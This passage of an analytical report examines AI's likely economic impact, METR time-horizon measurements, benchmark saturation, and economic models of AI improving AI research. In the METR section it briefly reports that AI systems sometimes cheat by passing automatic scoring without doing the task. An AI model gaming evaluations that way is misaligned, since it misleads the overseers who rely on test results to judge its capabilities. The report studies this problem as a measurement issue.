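| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Electricians and builders do so well in the extreme scenario because they have become the weak links. The economy needs more of their work, and laid-off office workers can't quickly learn to do it. Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

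The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive workers' wages could fall freely, only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI.

Growth of 15.4% is nearly eight times the normal rate but well short of the 30% threshold for explosive growth. It is fast because AI takes over much existing work within a few years, not because of a research loop. In the extreme scenario, a larger economy spends more on research, but by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Growth would eventually slow as AI ran out of cognitive tasks to take over.

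### How much capital investors supply

Korinek and colleagues assume that when the return from renting out capital rises by 1%, investors supply 3% more capital. They also test other values, including one at which investors supply any amount of capital at the same return.

| Extra capital for a 1% higher return | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
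|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

GDP rises in every case, but average wages fall if capital is scarce, because companies then compete for a limited supply of machines and the machines' owners take the gains. The chosen value of 3% is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would suggest. Korinek and colleagues defend it by arguing that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that companies can build it in a year or two. The claim that average wages rise in all three scenarios therefore depends on a continued supply of money and equipment for the data-centre boom.

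### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that current data can't rule out any of them. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the ordinary growth of 2026 fits the extreme scenario as well as the modest one. They also ran the model on the answers of 3,259 American adults. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario, but this reflects public expectations and doesn't make that scenario more likely.

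The model leaves out recessions, financial crises, catastrophic risks from AI and rapid progress in robotics. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political obstacles to this list, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development. Consumer demand is another large gap, because the model calculates what the economy could produce and assumes that somebody buys it, even with one cognitive worker in six unemployed.

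The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and earns more if businesses believe that AI will transform the economy. The paper states that its views are not necessarily the company's, and lays out its equations and assumptions so that other economists can check them. But its starting figure for how many tasks AI affects comes from records of how people use Claude, and the economists used Claude to help with research and writing.

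Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that outside economists who read a draft disagreed about which scenarios were realistic. Some thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

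An economy growing at the extreme scenario's rate would expand tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. Nolan reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll says five things would all have to go right. Automation would have to spread faster than ever before, people would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and there would have to be enough demand for all the new output. The economy would also have to avoid a major AI-related cyber incident that scared off investors, and AI would have to start improving itself through automated research.

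The model can't test that last condition, because it lets better ideas raise workers' productivity but not make AI more capable. Korinek and colleagues instead include any self-improvement in the gains they assume for each task, so they call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound.

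## Tests of AI systems since 2023

AI has had little visible effect on national productivity figures so far, so people who expect an acceleration more often cite tests of the AI systems themselves. The best-known tests come from METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, which estimates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. For the best systems, that length has lately grown about eightfold a year. The tests are strong evidence that AI is improving very fast, but weaker evidence that the pace is still rising.

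### How METR measures a time horizon

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group first pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The average time of the successful attempts usually becomes the length of the task. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length:

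p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human working time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two horizons determine the whole curve, with b at about 0.585, and therefore the chance of success at other task lengths.

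| Task length for a person | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and METR expects someone who already knew the code would often need less time.

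### Doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The last two rows of the table come from later METR results.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
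| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a new set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information for the figure.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the measure, estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and perhaps less since 2024. METR published new estimates in January 2026, which depend heavily on the starting year (METR 2026).

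| Start of the period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If growth sped up, a later start date gives a shorter doubling time, because a longer period averages in the slower growth of the early years. But a shorter period contains fewer models, so a single unusual result at the end can change the estimate a lot.

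METR's estimated time horizon rose from 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later. That is two doublings, or one every three months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The doubling time would be eight months if the true figure were 5 hours, and about six weeks if it were 66.

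### Too few long tasks

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and by 2026 the best models were solving most of METR's tasks. The suite it introduced that January contains 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Human timings are expensive. Testing two people on each of 30 tasks that take a full working week would require 2,400 hours of skilled labour.

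The choice of tasks also changes the trend. When METR switched to the new suite, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The error was modest, equal to less than six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

Cheating can affect the time horizon far more. AI systems sometimes pass the automatic scoring without doing the task, and METR's reviewers must then decide how to score the attempt. Suppose a model passes 20 of the 31 longest tasks, but reviewers find that it cheated on ten of those 20. Its success rate is 65% if the ten count as passes and 32% if they count as failures. On a curve as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, that difference changes the time horizon about tenfold.

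METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on the January suite are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Faisal reports that horizons still double about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), somewhat slower than the 89 days measured in January. Because the tasks differ, this does not prove a slowdown, but it gives no sign that doubling times are shrinking.

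### Fast progress and accelerating progress

A time horizon that doubles every four months is growing exponentially. Forecasts of runaway growth usually depend on hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter, and that pattern is hard to detect early.

A mild acceleration in the growth of time horizons would be hard to detect in its first year. A 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches 128 hours after a year. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula reaches infinity after 40 months. Yet after a year, the accelerating horizon is only about 30% longer than the steadily doubling one, a difference that would fall within the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6. After two years, it is more than six times as long. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better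 than a hyperbola did, but a mild acceleration could easily have started since.

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty at the same time, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026.

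Epoch found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. With data up to September 2026, it estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. So the rate nearly doubled once and has stayed about the same since. This fits METR's results fairly well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double about every four months at 14 points a year.

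Any apparent acceleration in the four scores would disappear if GPT-5 had scored two points higher. The index rose at 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and at nearly 16 from GPT-5 to Astra. With the higher GPT-5 score, those rates would have been 14.5 and just under 14.

The best evidence that AI progress is accelerating comes from one company, Anthropic. METR examined the company's unpublished test results for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI's contribution to its own development.

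Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. The unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which would explain how one company sped up while the industry's best score rose steadily. METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The finding deserves weight, but it covers one company for one year, which is too short to tell a second step from a continuing rise.

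Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has a unit of AI capability that means the same thing at every level, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. A steady doubling of the time horizon overstates recent progress if going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is a bigger achievement than going from one week to two, and understates it if the longer step is harder. The sensible course is to ask whether a particular measure accelerated, and then whether others did too.

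### How quickly benchmarks run out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's hardest mathematics benchmark, a fixed set of 50 test problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

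The two scores come from different problem sets, however. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original set with a corrected version, which has 43 problems in this tier, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections on that scale cannot explain a rise from 5% to nearly 98%, but they make it hard to trace exactly how scores changed in between.

ARC-AGI-3 puts players into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5% around its release in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what information stays available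 to the model. The difference between 30% and 99.9% therefore reflects a change of harness as well as progress in the model.

Such leaps in test scores are poor evidence of whether AI progress is accelerating. If all the problems in a test are about equally hard, a model that improves slightly can go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all. On a test with a wider range of difficulty, the same improvement might raise the score by ten percentage points. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, however much the models improve.

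### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can usually check the answer. Real work often involves other people, unclear goals and results that a program can't check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He thinks METR should have made that its main result.

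The newest tests support part of this objection. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam uses records of research work inside AI companies to estimate horizons on real tasks. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. By his figures, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

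METR replies that the trend matters more than the level. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends from very different starting points. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. October's agents thus did better on the longer tasks than March's had done on tasks half as long, which means that the agents' time horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

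Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October. Both results can be true, because a model can get better at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable at easy ones. A 40-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a week of an employee's work, though the models have still improved.

### Is 50% good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar for systems whose main weakness is unreliability. METR answers that the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

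A 50% success rate can still be valuable where answers are easy to check, because a user can run the system again after a failure. Repeated attempts are not independent, however, so they help less than the 94% chance of at least one success that four independent attempts would give. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited attempts would therefore solve about two-thirds of these tasks, and someone would still have to recognise the right answers. For work that is hard to check, such as a change to a hospital's records system, even the 80% figure is generous.

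### The money behind the curve

AI developers have also been spending far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If that growth continued, their yearly investment would exceed the present output of the US economy in less than seven years. The steady line on METR's chart, like the growth of chip density, may depend on an input that cannot keep growing at this rate.

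Some of the faster growth since 2024 may also come from a one-time shift of computing towards reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behaviour behind the successful ones. A developer that raises this training from 1% of its computing to 50% can expand it 50-fold without buying more chips. After that, this training can grow only about as fast as the developer's total computing. *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecast that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

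Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR, however, says it is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle this while so much of the evidence is secret.

A system that can do a week of programming is useful to a buyer whether its makers relied on better ideas or larger data centres. But the difference matters for forecasts, because growth that depends on investors doubling their spending every year or two is not self-sustaining.

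METR has tried to account for cost by measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, so at larger budgets people achieved more for the same money. The human figure is based on interviews and an AI model's estimates, and METR calls it very uncertain.

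### From AI scores to technology in general

According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have cited METR's chart as a sign that machines will soon do most of what skilled people can do, while others have cited it as a sign of approaching doom. The tasks behind the chart come mainly from programming, AI research and cybersecurity. The chart does not measure the number of jobs AI could take over or the chance of a catastrophe.

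The measured speed-up is also narrow. Epoch AI found it on three measures that mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure, on which models could not use outside tools, showed no clear acceleration, though Epoch had too little early data to rule one out.

The time horizon grew about 180-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. American output per hour grew by two or three per cent a year over roughly the same period. The economic models with weak links predict this kind of gap. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however quickly an AI system designed the drug, so even a year-long time horizon in programming would be poor evidence of how soon new medicines will arrive.

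## AI systems doing AI research

Most AI research, unlike a drug trial, happens on computers, so AI systems may speed up their own field sooner than any other. Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI speeding up AI research, and some developers already plan for this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway feedback loop. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but economists who have since modelled the loop mathematically find that it can also die out.

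### Good's loop on fixed hardware

Suppose that AI software does all the research on AI software, and that it runs on a fixed stock of computers. Let Q be the total research done so far and A the quality of the software, measured by how much research it gets out of each computer. Then

A = Q^r, with dQ/dt = A

The exponent r, the return to research, is the number of times software quality Q doubles when total research doubles. Quality grows at the percentage rate r·Q^(r−1), which rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

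The table starts Q and A at 1 and gives the time that each doubling of software quality takes.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.29 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Second | 0.21 | 0.69 | 4 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.69 | 8 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.69 | 16 |

Fully automating research is not enough to make progress accelerate. With r at 0.5, progress slows down even though machines do all the research, because each improvement adds more to the difficulty of finding the next one than to the speed of the search. With r at 2, by contrast, infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time.

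This r corresponds to the ratio λ/β in the economic models, where the estimate for the whole US economy was about 0.32. At that value the loop would die out, so an explosion requires research to yield much higher returns in AI software than in the average field.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's criticism

Chalmers argues, without any data on research, that AI systems could design increasingly intelligent successors. He relies on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 25 generations the machines will be more than ten times as intelligent as the first.

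Chalmers also describes how this could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so intelligence would never rise by more than about 21% in total. He finds this unlikely, because small differences in ability between people seem to make a large difference to what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while most people invent nothing of importance. But the argument is about generations, not years. If each generation took twice as long as the one before, intelligence would keep rising by 10% a generation, but progress per year would slow.

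The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that it is an extraordinary claim that growth will be sustained over so many generations, and that its defenders offer little evidence for it. He cites bottlenecks, the physical limits of hardware, and the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting.

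Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, but falling research productivity does not by itself stop the loop. Ideas are getting harder to find both in computer chips and in the economy as a whole, yet the two differ widely in r. Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2 for chips, which gives an r of 5 if researchers never duplicate one another's work. For the whole economy, r is about 0.32, which is below the threshold. The chess evidence also depends on the scale, because every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds.

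### Estimates of the return to research

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) presents estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates are very uncertain, with much of the probability above 1 and some below. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data on research effort and its results are poor.

A single r may also be too simple. Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the usual models let enough weak researchers replace a strong one. These models imply that enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research an AI system does per computer on tasks it can already do, from capability,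 which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

An intelligence explosion needs a return above 1 on both AI's efficiency and its capability, meaning the range of tasks it can do, because neither can replace the other. If AI could do half of the research tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research effort about sixfold at most, because people would still have to do the rest. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold. Both figures assume the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli uses (0.61). If AI learned to do more tasks but became no more efficient, a fixed stock of computers would have to cover all of them.

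In this model, AI never takes over all research tasks, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate the return on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from these ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. That share was zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ about tenfold, so measuring it better would help most in settling whether to expect an explosion.

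The 49% reflects uncertainty within one model, and that model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. With a return just above 1, progress would also accelerate too slowly to look like much of an explosion for a long time. If r is 1.07 in the simple loop, each doubling takes about 4% less time than the last. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the next one would still take nearly two-thirds as long as the first.

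### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test most of their ideas about AI by training models, which takes computing power. If the amount of hardware is fixed, a million AI systems doing research might spend most of their time waiting for results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson works out what the compute-bottleneck objection implies if researchers and computing power have equal weight and the number of researchers rises without limit.

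| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the elasticity in AI research were similar, progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today, and it would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

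Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists estimated manufacturing's elasticities of substitution between labour and capital from cases in which the ratio of the two varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. Their estimates cover adding workers but not making them cleverer or faster. Better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments.

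One objection is that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that the number of those stays fixed. Davidson answers that this number has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest models have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet algorithms have kept improving. His answer is reasonable, but laboratories also hired many more researchers over those years, which may have made up for the loss. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, despite such bottlenecks, software improvements within a single year will match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training hardware. He calls the note rough and the numbers very tentative.

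Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power can substitute for researchers in AI research, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using far more of it per employee, substitution is probably easy. Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough to make an intelligence explosion plausible.

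They then allowed for the growing size of experiments. In this version, companies need a certain number of near-frontier experiments, each of which has become more expensive as models have grown. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

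The data are not enough to choose between the two versions. There are only 27 yearly observations, and for every company and year Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used a third as much computing power as training. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor throughout, that error would not distort the results, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could distort both. Even the favourable result fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, and any value below 1 means that computing power eventually becomes a bottleneck.

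### Cunningham and colleagues' models

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026), by nine researchers from METR and several universities, is the fullest treatment so far. "Recursive self-improvement" is the usual name for AI improving AI, but some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own progress and others only to full automation. The paper uses narrower terms instead.

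| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to it tomorrow |
| Automatability of research | AI alone can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost, whether or not companies use it that way |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs |
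| Intelligence explosion | Capabilities become infinite in a finite time |

AI has had feedback loops for a long time, and none of the first three conditions guarantees the next.

Cunningham and colleagues then build up a series of models, each of which adds something to a standard account of innovation.

| What the model includes | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Human researchers and existing algorithms | No acceleration in practice, because ideas get harder to find |
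| AI that helps to improve algorithms | Acceleration, if the help is large enough |
| Limited experiments, data and computers to run AI researchers | A loop that weakens as one of these runs short |
| Separate abilities for AI research and for other work | Algorithms that accelerate while the economy does not |
| AI that can improve only some algorithms | A temporary spurt |
| Revenue that pays for more chips and data | Acceleration even if the research loop is too weak on its own |

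Forecasters can easily overlook the possibility that progress will speed up only temporarily. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them. Training becomes twice as efficient, but progress then stops until someone improves the other process. Rapid progress can therefore meet the condition for acceleration for a while without leading to an explosion.

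The condition itself uses elasticities, here meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another:

a + b·c > 1

Here a measures how strongly new algorithmic improvements respond to existing algorithms, b measures how strongly they respond to AI capabilities, and c measures how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms. In industries such as farming and chip making, a is well below 1. If a were 0.4, b times c would have to exceed 0.6.

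To connect this with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is r again. One can estimate it by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort.

### A rough calculation

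According to earlier work, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so a given level of capability needs a third as much computing power for training as it did a year before. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. Efficiency has therefore grown about as fast as the inputs to research, which puts the return to research at about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, a 1% increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 0.065 points, and they assume that a 1% improvement in algorithms has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per index point.

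Almost nobody has measured the productivity gain per point, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the progress of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough, although they think it is getting stronger.

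The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The estimates they list range from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to 10-fold a year for the whole development process. The table shows their calculation repeated with different values, under the same assumption that research effort triples each year. The last two columns give the product of the three factors, which has to exceed 1.

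| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point | Product if AI made research 4 times as productive | Product if AI made it twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The loop would already be self-sustaining if the highest estimate and the fourfold gain were both correct. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the product is below 1 in every row if the true gain is twofold.

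An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be nearly 19% per point, above the threshold. The calculation gives reasonable grounds for doubting that a self-sustaining loop drove AI progress between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it is a much weaker basis for a forecast.

The assumption that better algorithms work as well as extra hardware may be too optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. If a new algorithm pays off only on a larger model, AI researchers with fixed hardware will soon stop benefiting from their discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have favoured such algorithms because they expected more hardware, and that they might look for different ones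 if the supply stopped growing.

Companies could settle much of this by publishing what they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers. They could also randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, the paper suggests starting by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

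### Trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on how much AI helps with technical work. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

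The trial tested early-2025 tools on developers who needed little help, so it is poor evidence about what later systems can do. It is better evidence about how well developers judge the tools' effect on their own work, since they got even the direction of that effect wrong.

METR began a follow-up later that year and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. Many developers refused to take part or held back certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the follow-up probably missed some of the work on which AI helps most. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a May 2026 METR survey estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4-fold to twofold.

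### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published much larger numbers, all of them self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff's estimate of their productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about 8-fold |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% |
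| Anthropic | Research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for 2025 models |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing spent on running AI for coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

The 26% figure covers work that Claude led under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate that work. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is in spending, and the share may have been tiny at the start. The increase still shows that the company considers AI worth a lot of scarce computing power.

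None of these figures measures the pace of progress. If AI makes half of all research work four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, research as a whole goes only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's assessment found no sustained doubling of its pace, though METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up there, which is close to a doubling. Either way, the gain in pace is well below what the staff's estimates and the code counts suggest.

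OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although the company's October figures showed clear gains on longer tasks.

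OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame described a paper by more than 20 researchers. Some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Even if AI automates research by these dates, whether progress then keeps speeding up will depend on how much improvement additional research yields.

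### Case studies by outside researchers

Outsiders have tried giving AI systems whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

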